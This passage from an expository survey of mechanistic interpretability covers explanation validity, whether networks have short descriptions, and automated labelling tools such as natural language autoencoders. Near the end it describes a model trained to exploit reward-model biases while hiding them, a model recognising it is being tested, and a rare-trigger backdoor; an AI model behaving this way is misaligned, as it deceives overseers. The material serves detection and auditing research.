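Sutter and colleagues showed that training can produce maps like this. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a complicated map, it perfectly fitted even Pythia language models with random parameters. It also fitted trained models that were too small to learn the task, though less well. A perfect score in this test therefore doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

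Researchers usually make the test meaningful again by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't carry out a long calculation. With a linear map, the algorithm came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and the score rose roughly as the model's ability improved, as one would expect if the map were finding something the model had learned.

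But the restriction to linear maps works only if networks represent the relevant variables linearly, and there is evidence that they represent some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear maps in this experiment but say they can't formally justify this. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps link features that have no causal connection in the model. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

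Researchers have had a similar dispute about whether an intervention can get the right result in the wrong way. Makelov and others warned in 2023 that swapping activations can activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which creates an illusion of understanding. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that by this definition even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group partly defended the explanations by arguing that they still let people predict and control the model. Whether that is enough depends on what the explanation is for. A normally inactive pathway can be used to steer a model, but it can't explain an answer the model gave without the intervention.

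Another restriction is to test the map on sentences it wasn't trained on. Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. If the map had found where the model represents the order of the names, changing the names shouldn't have mattered much. Researchers can use this test without deciding in advance how the network represents things.

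### Several interpretations at once

Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without claiming that only one of these levels is real, and the best level depends on what they want to explain. On this view, it may not matter that one sparse autoencoder has a single feature for "bank" while a larger one has several. Williams and colleagues would judge each set of features by how well it helps people predict and change what the network does.

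Programmers already describe the same code in different ways for different readers. The late-fee function charges people for overdue books. It also returns zero, $ab$ or $c$, and at a lower level it makes a processor compare and multiply binary numbers. All three descriptions are true. Someone who has been overcharged needs the first, while an engineer who suspects a fault in the processor needs the third.

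This solves part of the problem, but Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations that compete at the same level. If a network checks whether both inputs are 1 according to one account, and never does according to another, calling the accounts different perspectives doesn't resolve the contradiction. They point out that physics also has rival formulations, such as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different quantities but predict the same experimental results. A researcher can choose between accounts like these for convenience.

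When two accounts make different predictions, an experiment can help rank them. For example, the account that neuron 221 responds to "questions about songs" predicts which Wikipedia text will activate it, and that prediction fails. Similarly, the Clock and Pizza accounts of a network that does addition predict different results when circles are removed from the network, so removing them helps distinguish the two.

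New inputs help only if the accounts disagree on them, and such inputs may be hard to find. XOR has only four inputs, so researchers would have to rely on interventions to separate its rival explanations. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Two accounts of it might agree on a million ordinary prompts and differ only when a prompt contains a rare trigger, such as the year 2024 in Hubinger's experiment.

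## Whether a large network has a short description

Even if researchers agreed on the right interpretation of every part of a language model, the full description might be too long for anyone to use. Some critics of interpretability think this is unavoidable, because they believe that understanding something means compressing it. A rule for calculating late fees, for example, replaces a table of every possible fee. If a network has no description much shorter than its parameters, there may be no such rule for it.

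### Understanding as compression

Lillicrap and Kording make this case with two games in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody knows how many rules it would take to play Go perfectly. People have long tried to teach Go through books, with limited success. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the useful rules have a heavy tail, meaning that the rules left out of any short list still matter a lot.

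They argue that most of the information in a network comes from the world, which is complicated. Under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand those lines well. After training, the network has millions of weights that store what it learned from photographs. Much of this information is irregular. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and in one famous song they are red. Nobody could work out one of these facts from the others, so a description that leaves them out describes a system with less information about balloons. A description that preserves all the system's abilities must therefore be long, but people can hold only short ones in mind.

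In 2019, the evidence that large networks have no short description was indirect. Researchers who compressed networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, couldn't easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A person reading one number per second could get through that many in 28 hours, but Lillicrap and Kording stress that the compressed networks were no easier to understand. They present their conclusion as a conjecture and allow that researchers may yet find a language for describing trained networks compactly. A good test of such a language would be whether programmers could use it to write a strong Go program without training a network.

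AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Hendrycks and Hiscott, applies the argument to current models. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can easily work with might be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would compress the model by a factor of more than a billion. If this were possible, they argue, the model probably didn't need to be so large. They also expect short explanations to leave out edge cases, the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer and where the risks often are.

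*Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (Schwartz, 2022) describes a similar loss in physics. Neural networks can identify top quarks from their decay products better than traditional methods. Physicists can extract a few meaningful quantities from such a network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz considers this extra performance the main reason to use the network, and expects a growing gap between what people can interpret and what machines can do.

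The point about edge cases is stronger than the point about file size. Ten lines of code were enough to describe the modular-addition network's procedure, so a description can be much shorter than the parameters. A paragraph is also an unreasonable target, since nobody expects to understand a bank's software from a single paragraph. A description can also be short because it relies on what the reader already knows or can look up. Anyone with an atlas can fill in the details of "It knows the capital of every country", but that description leaves out which capitals the model gets wrong.

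### Short programs without short explanations

A system with a short description can still be hard to explain. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram studied systems much simpler than neural networks. One was a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed table. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so with three possible colours the table has 27 entries and takes only about 43 bits to write down.

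Wolfram wanted a table that would make a pattern grow from a single cell and die out after exactly 40 steps. He started with a table that did nothing, changed one entry at a time at random, and discarded changes that moved the pattern's lifetime further from 40. This worked, and repeated attempts produced different tables. None of them seemed to use a recognisable mechanism, such as a counter that stops at 40.

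Wolfram explains this by computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if running it is about the fastest way to find out what it will do. In his view, training finds processes like this that happen to give the right results, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones were lying around. Anyone can trace the steps of such a process, but he doesn't expect them to find a "general narrative explanation" of why it works. His tables remain unexplained even though they are tiny, so this is a different problem from the one Lillicrap and Kording describe, in which facts about balloons are easy to understand but take a lot of space.

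Wolfram's experiments are weak evidence about language models. He judged the systems mostly by looking at pictures of them, and a network can look disorderly until someone finds the right tool, as the networks that multiply modulo 113 did. In a related system, he could build a simple solution by hand that random changes normally missed, so the disorder may come partly from his search method. Training on modular addition, by contrast, did produce a regular procedure. Wolfram also accepts that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" that follow simpler laws, but he doesn't know whether people could learn anything they want to know from the pockets in a neural network.

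### How quickly the list might grow

If a network's description has to be a list of procedures, its length depends on how much of the network's work rare procedures do. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a model that makes it possible to estimate this. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. One quantum might be continuing a sequence of numbers, and another might be a single fact. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first. How often text calls for each one follows a power law, so the quantum in place $k$ is useful with probability

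$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Adding up the probabilities of all the quanta after the first $n$ gives the share of uses that those $n$ don't cover:

$$U(n) = \sum_{k>n} p_k \propto n^{-\alpha} \quad \text{(approximately)}$$

Michaud and colleagues used this to explain why a network's loss falls smoothly as the network grows, even if it learns each skill suddenly. The same formula applies to a researcher who describes procedures one by one, starting with the most common. To halve the uncovered share, the researcher must go from $n$ procedures to a larger number $n'$, where

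$$\left(\frac{n'}{n}\right)^{-\alpha} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{n'}{n} = 2^{1/\alpha}$$

In six Pythia language models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083. If $\alpha$ is 0.08, halving the uncovered share takes about 5,800 ($2^{12.5}$) times as many procedures.

| Procedures described | Share of uses covered if $\alpha$ = 0.08 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% |
| 1 million | 68% |
| 1 billion | 82% |
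| 1 trillion | 90% |

These figures come from a model, and nobody has counted the procedures in a real network. The clearest support for the model comes from an artificial task of 500 small puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether three particular bits added up to an odd or even number, and some puzzles appeared much more often than others. Networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. Michaud and colleagues built the structure the model assumes into this task, so the result shows only that the explanation works when the data has that structure.

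For language, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens together if small changes to the same parameters would affect their predictions similarly. Many of the groups made sense, including one made up of tokens that continued number sequences. Group sizes fell with an exponent of −1.24, while their theory predicted −1.08. They consider this close enough because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

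That uncertainty greatly affects the calculation. If the exponent is −1.24, then $\alpha$ is 0.24, and halving the uncovered share takes only 18 times as many procedures. The 5,800 figure also includes skills that the network never learned, which don't need to be interpreted. If a network had learned exactly a million quanta and $\alpha$ were 0.08, the 1,000 most common would account for 66% of the times it used any of them, and describing about 20,000 in total would halve the remainder.

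There may also be no separate units to count. The Pythia models' predictions of most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta contribute to each of these predictions, but they say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns comes in separate pieces. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model accurately predicts how loss falls as networks get larger but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still builds on the idea, using it to derive a formula for how a network's size and the amount of distinct text it sees jointly limit what it learns.

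Michaud and colleagues thought the hypothesis was hopeful for interpretability. If it is right, researchers could understand a network by listing its quanta, and might then be able to translate them into something like code. The hypothesis does not cover how much work each quantum would take to understand. That work would decrease if, as Cammarata suggests, each piece makes the next one easier to place.

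### Many narrow rules for one operation

The list could be much shorter if a few general procedures accounted for most of the network's behavior. Arithmetic is a good place to look for such a procedure, because a program can subtract any two numbers with `a - b`. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models do arithmetic, concentrating on Llama3-8B.

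Their main example is the prompt "226 - 68 =". To find which parts of the model mattered, they replaced the activations of one part at a time with those from a prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =". A few attention heads copied information about the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model then produced the answer. For each operation, the 200 most important neurons in each of these 16 layers, 3,200 in total, were enough for the model to do well.

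None of these neurons seems to do subtraction in general. One is active when the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the two numbers is even or falls within a certain range. If another neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, it and the first would together give 158, 168 and 178 the highest scores, and a third neuron could raise one of them above the other two. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. It takes far more space to describe than the general rule, but far less than a table of answers.

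| Way to subtract whole numbers up to 1,000, without negative results | What a description has to list |
|---|---|
| General rule | `a - b` |
| Llama3-8B | About 3,200 neurons, most of them with narrow rules |
| Table of answers | 501,501 answers |

Nikankin and colleagues used software to match 91% of the 3,200 neurons to types of rule they had defined. When they switched off all the neurons matched to one type, accuracy on the prompts that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other prompts. The model still got many of the covered prompts right, partly because several other types of rule also supported the correct answer.

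The rules were worse at explaining the model's mistakes. Prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. A researcher with a list of the rules would know roughly how the model subtracts, but to predict which problems it gets wrong, they would also need to know exactly how strongly each neuron supports an answer, which a short description leaves out.

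Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves, so they may have missed a simpler pattern that connects them. Other researchers have found that language models trained further on arithmetic contain waves like those in the modular-addition network, but Nikankin and colleagues think these are only part of the mechanism. Their models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it difficult to work digit by digit, as children learn to do at school. A model that reads one digit at a time might use a more general procedure. Still, the result shows that a network's method for a task can need a long description even when the task itself has a very short one.

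### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Researchers can test how much an interpretation compresses a network by using it to prove something about the network's performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has a single attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. On average, they get 99.92% of sequences right.

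The procedure can be described in one sentence. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one smaller, so it attends mostly to the largest and then copies what it attends to.

A compact proof uses an interpretation like this to guarantee a minimum accuracy with as little calculation as possible. Without any knowledge of the network, someone would have to run all 16,777,216 sequences. But according to the interpretation, the order of the numbers hardly matters and the head just copies, so the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. For the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30, it checks sequences made up of 50, 30 and 12, and sequences made up of 50, 30 and 7, then uses the worst of these results for the original sequence.

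| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the interpretation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The first shortcut makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the network, and more faithful interpretations gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can use this method to test any causal explanation of a network's mechanism, however they found it.

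The guarantees get worse because the network contains small numbers that the interpretation doesn't explain. When Gross and colleagues removed one set of these numbers, accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary ablation would suggest that they are harmless noise. A proof can't assume this, so it has to either check how the noise affects every case, which makes it long, or allow for the worst possible combination of errors. For example, 100 errors of size 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random, but they add up to 1 if they all have the same sign. One short proof that used only a standard matrix method to bound part of the noise guaranteed an accuracy of 0.0003%, much worse than guessing.

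Even a network that does one simple thing can have a short description of its procedure but no known short description of the rest of its computation. This remainder is noise that can build up quickly as it passes through more parts, so the problem is likely to be much worse in a network with 64 layers.

### Descriptions that people consult

A long description can still be useful. People can look things up in an encyclopedia without reading all of it because the entries are organised. The twenty-line program is easy to understand in the same way, although no simple rule can reproduce the counts in its "followers" table. A person can understand how a system uses its facts without memorising them, which is a good reply to the claim that all understanding is compression.

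The reply works best if a network keeps its facts separate from its general procedures, as the program does. Networks don't always seem to do this, since the arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B spread a general operation over thousands of narrow rules. But some procedures in language models are general. The two attention heads in the Okafor example can copy a name that never appeared in training, so one short description covers an unlimited number of names. Such procedures may be worth describing even if the whole network has no short description.

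The description needed for a single input may also be fairly short. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into parts, only about 2% of the parts mattered at each position in the text. Someone investigating one strange answer could look up those parts and ignore the others, if the descriptions were accurate and explained how the parts affect one another. However, the descriptions would be much more useful for answering a particular question than for discovering which questions to ask.

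### Understanding enough for a purpose

Many practical tasks don't require a complete description of the network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, tests that stand in for a real goal. The team advises researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and to develop complicated ones only if these fail.

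*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, which is the model's ability to recognise that it is taking a test. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, worked better than more complex methods and did not require a full account of the model.

Nanda, who leads the team, once hoped for much more, but he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Hendrycks and Hiscott agree about the limits but go further. They want funding to shift from mechanistic interpretability to methods that study and change patterns across many neurons at once.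 They note that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can rarely say in advance how an important discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to. This is a reason to keep some exploratory research, which the DeepMind team allows for but recommends limiting in time and ending with a proxy task. Proxy tasks show fairly quickly when a method doesn't work, but success on one shows only that the method is useful for that task and others like it.

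### What the unread part could contain

Partial understanding of a model can reveal a harmful procedure but can't rule one out, because it may be in the part that nobody has read. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

Researchers who start with a model's most common procedures could describe most of what it does and still miss a fault that depends on a rare trigger. The compact proofs have a similar gap. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves nearly 790,000 sequences on which the network might be wrong, and doesn't limit how bad the wrong answers could be.

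Checking parts at random would be fairer but still not enough. Suppose a model has a million parts and researchers find nothing harmful in a random sample of 3,000. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1 part in 1,000 is harmful, which still allows for about 1,000 harmful parts. The calculation also assumes that researchers can recognise a harmful part without seeing what it does in combination with others.

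People who read ordinary programs can sometimes rule out a problem without reading all the code. This is harder in a transformer, because every later layer can read what an earlier layer adds to the residual stream. To show that a neuron can't contribute to a harmful answer, a researcher would have to find out what it writes and what the later layers do with it, so they couldn't rule it out without studying it.

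## Using AI systems to do the interpreting

A researcher who spent ten minutes on each of Qwen3-32B's 1,638,400 neurons would have to work full-time for more than 130 years. Language models can read examples and write labels much faster, so researchers now often use one AI system to interpret another. Someone still has to check which labels are right.

### Label, predict and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how this worked. For each neuron, software ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly. GPT-4 read these texts, along with the activations, and wrote a short label. Then GPT-4, acting as a simulator, used only the label to predict the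 neuron's activation on each token of a text. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted activations $s$ and the real ones $a$:

$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(s-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2 \sum (s-\bar s)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. Here is a made-up neuron with two possible labels:

| Token | Real activation | Prediction from "days of the week" | Prediction from "days and months" |
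|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| met | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| May | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| **Score** | | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The first label omits one of the two tokens that activate the neuron and still scores 0.76. A stricter test replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the network's output changes. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation because the stricter test took a lot of compute and the two gave reasonably similar results.

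OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons but acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 labels, about 1 in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and most of those were for neurons that weren't very interesting. People also wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. But scores fell sharply for neurons in larger models, which people most need help interpreting.

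The researchers got much better scores by letting software adjust the unit as well as the label. The software started from a random direction in one layer, then repeatedly wrote a label and shifted the direction to match the label's predictions. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. These scores show that the layer contains directions that are easy to label, but not that the network uses them.

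### Cheaper labels and cheaper tests

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the method to the features of sparse autoencoders. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, to label each feature from 40 extracts of 32 tokens each. At the prices of the time, a million labels cost $200. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more expensive model, didn't score much higher.

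Predicting an activation for every token takes far more compute than writing the label, so Paulo and colleagues replaced it with simpler questions. In detection, a model reads the label and an extract and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the extract. In fuzzing, some tokens in the extract are marked, and the model decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. Another test, which takes even less compute, uses a small model to measure how similar the label is to extracts with and without the feature. The researchers compared the scores with human ratings of the labels for 81 features.

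| Test | Cost for 100,000 labels | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Predict every activation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Similarity | About $50 | 0.32 |

With only 81 features, the difference between 0.69 and 0.60 could be chance, but fuzzing was clearly no worse than the expensive test.

The choice of extracts affects the label. An explainer given only the strongest activations tends to write a narrow label that misses weaker ones, while one given the full range can write a label that is too vague. One feature got the label "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most nouns. The label scored 0.68 for detection, where guessing would score 0.5.

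Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one with no simple pattern in its activating texts, but switching it on made the model produce words about reputation. So they added a test of whether a label fits the text a model writes after someone changes the feature. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a low score may mean only that the explainer labelled the feature by the texts that activate it rather than by its effect on the output.

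### High-scoring labels that are wrong

A label can also have a high score and still be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether a neuron was active on all texts that referred to the concept in its label and on no others, and whether the model used the neuron to handle that concept. To test the second for a neuron labelled "days of the week", a researcher might copy its activation from a text about Monday into one about Friday and see whether the model treats the day as Monday. Even the labels with the most confident scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts in their labels.

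The causal result may mean that the labels are wrong, or that each neuron does too little by itself to change the output, since many neurons can contribute to the same concept. Either way, someone who used these labels to choose which neurons to edit would usually not get the intended effect.

The error rates are less surprising given how rarely a feature is active. According to Paulo and colleagues, the texts that activate a sparse autoencoder feature make up less than 0.01% of the relevant texts. Suppose a label fits 90% of the texts that activate a feature and 1% of the texts that don't. On a test with equal numbers of both, predictions based on the label would be right 94.5% of the time. In a million ordinary texts, 100 of which activate the feature, the label would fit 90 of those and 9,999 others, so more than 99% of the texts it fits wouldn't activate the feature.

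It can also be unclear whether a label in ordinary language is right. "Days of the week", for example, might or might not include "weekend" and a character called Friday. Atkinson and Feucht report that Huang and colleagues suggested a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. A short function that checks for seven words would make clear what counts as a day of the week, but a function that detects a sense of righteousness would be hard to write.

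### What ten million labels would cost

Ten million labels would cost $2,000 at the 2024 price. Testing them all with fuzzing would cost another $67,600. Predicting every activation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one token at a time, would cost about $22 million.

If 10% of the labels were wrong, which may be optimistic, there would be a million wrong labels. Researchers can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample by hand. To get within a margin $E$ of the true rate $p$ with 95% confidence, they need about

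$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

labels, which hardly depends on how many labels there are in total.

| True error rate | Sample for a margin of 3 percentage points | Sample for a margin of 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 385 | 3,458 |
| 30% | 897 | 8,068 |
| 50% | 1,068 | 9,604 |

At 15 minutes per label, the smallest sample would take one person about two and a half weeks, and a sample of 3,458 would take over five months. A laboratory could do this, but it would learn only the average error rate. If 1,000 of the ten million features matter for safety, a random sample of 3,458 would probably contain none of them. Researchers would have to sample those features separately, and they would have to find them using the same labels whose accuracy is in doubt.

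People also make mistakes when they check labels. If they accepted 20% of the wrong labels and rejected 5% of the right ones, a true error rate of 10% would appear to be 12.5%, and a larger sample would not correct this.

Automatic scores can help by removing bad labels. If a test catches 80% of the wrong labels and also rejects 10% of the right ones, 8.3 million labels remain, of which 200,000 (2.4%) are wrong. That is a big improvement for $67,600, but the remaining wrong labels have all passed the test, so running it again won't find them.

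### Agents that run experiments

An explainer that sees only a fixed set of examples can't test its own guess. Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann led the 2024 work on MAIA, a system that lets a model test its guesses about networks that process images. According to Atkinson and Feucht, a researcher gives MAIA a question such as "what does neuron 42 activate for?" GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, then chooses experiments. It can look up the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images, edit existing ones and keep a log of the results. After several rounds, it returns a label. An agent like this could generate images of cars seen from the side to test whether neuron 4e:55 responds to cars or only to V shapes.

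MAIA's developers used new images to compare its neuron labels with those from a simpler labelling method and from human experimenters. A fresh copy of GPT-4 used each label to write descriptions of images that should activate the neuron and images that shouldn't. The developers pooled the descriptions from all three sources, and another copy of GPT-4 used each label to pick the seven descriptions most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely. The developers then measured the neuron's response to images matching each set. They also built artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels for these to the simpler method's, and slightly preferred them to those written by people with the same tools.

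The most convincing test measured how well a classifier performed, so it didn't depend on anyone's opinion of a label. The developers asked MAIA to find neurons that responded to a single dog breed whatever the background. A classifier that used only those neurons recognised breeds in the test images better than one that used all the neurons.

For text, Singh, Hsu and colleagues built a simpler system for summarising the phrases that activate a unit. Atkinson and Feucht report that it recovered 88% of the labels of artificial units. This fell to about 67% when the researchers gave it a restricted collection of texts or added a lot of noise. They point out that both figures may be too high, because the texts came from the same dataset as the correct labels.

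### Turning an activation into a paragraph

Unlike a label, which describes what a part of a model does over many texts, a natural language autoencoder describes what the model represents at one token of one text. Its input is the residual stream at one layer for that token, and its output is a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained these autoencoders for three Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

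The system resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with text in the middle instead of a list of features. A language model called the verbalizer turns the activations $h$ into a text $z$. A second language model, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The researchers measure success by the share of variation explained, which is 1 minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activations. It reached 0.6 to 0.8.

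Nothing in this formula requires the text to make sense to a person. In early experiments, some of it turned into gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers avoided this by first training both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary text. They asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the verbalizer's output, shuffled its points and translated it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

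Many of the details in the verbalizer's text are false. For a passage on Korean historical records, it got the subject right but named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that statements repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They established this by checking statements about the passages against the passages themselves, and they couldn't check statements about the model's reasoning in the same way.

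The researchers therefore used several indirect tests. For the couplet about the carrot, the text at the line break mentioned "rabbit", which fits the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Claude Opus 4.6's activations, and the model ended its rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

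In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's text mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. This is strong evidence because the training data exists independently of the verbalizer.

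They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented being in a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each conversation and had another model check whether the verbalizer's text referred to a test. That model flagged 4% of ordinary coding conversations, which was two conversations, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10, Opus itself never mentioned a test. When the researchers rewrote test questions to seem more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. The method therefore seems useful for comparing tests, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that Opus assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

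### Finding a planted motive

By 2026, researchers were giving agents whole investigations to carry out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an agent on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which other researchers had planted a hidden motive. The model's training texts had included an invented Oxford paper about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was towards recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

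The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and, in some trials, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It succeeded if it found that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them. Agents with the natural language autoencoder succeeded without access to the training data, and the autoencoder's text sometimes named the Oxford study. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help.

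The test was easier than a real investigation in one respect, because an earlier study had shown which layer represented the idea of reward-model bias, and the researchers trained the autoencoder on that layer. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned some individual biases but not the motive behind them. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use and would have to try several, training a separate autoencoder for each, which takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer also generates about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so it is impractical to apply it to every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

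### Words a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens gives a much shorter answer, a ranked list of words, and doesn't need a second language model to write it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it for Claude models. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would, on average, affect what the model writes now or later. For layer $\ell$, the average effect is the matrix

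$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 texts. To read an activation $h_\ell$, a researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then uses the model's own output table to score every token in the vocabulary.

Averaging over many texts is essential. In a question about how many legs a spider has, the direction for "spider" may raise the score of "8". In most other texts it doesn't, so the average links the direction mainly to "spider".

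When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, followed by 42 in later layers and 49 near the end. These are the results of the three steps of the calculation, and the model wrote only the last one. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions, usually up to 25 at once, can represent. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations.

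To test whether the model uses these words, the researchers swapped them in its activations. If an activation measures 0.9 along "spider" and 0.1 along "ant", a swap changes these values to 0.1 and 0.9 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. This swap changed the model's answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with one unstated step, like this one, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

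A direction from another method might have worked just as well, so the researchers found a direction without the lens for each unspoken concept in a larger set of 90 prompts. They averaged the activations from several prompts that implied the concept, then split the resulting direction into the part inside the J-space and the rest.

| What they swapped | Predicted answers |
|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 60% |
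| The part of the other direction inside the J-space | 61% |
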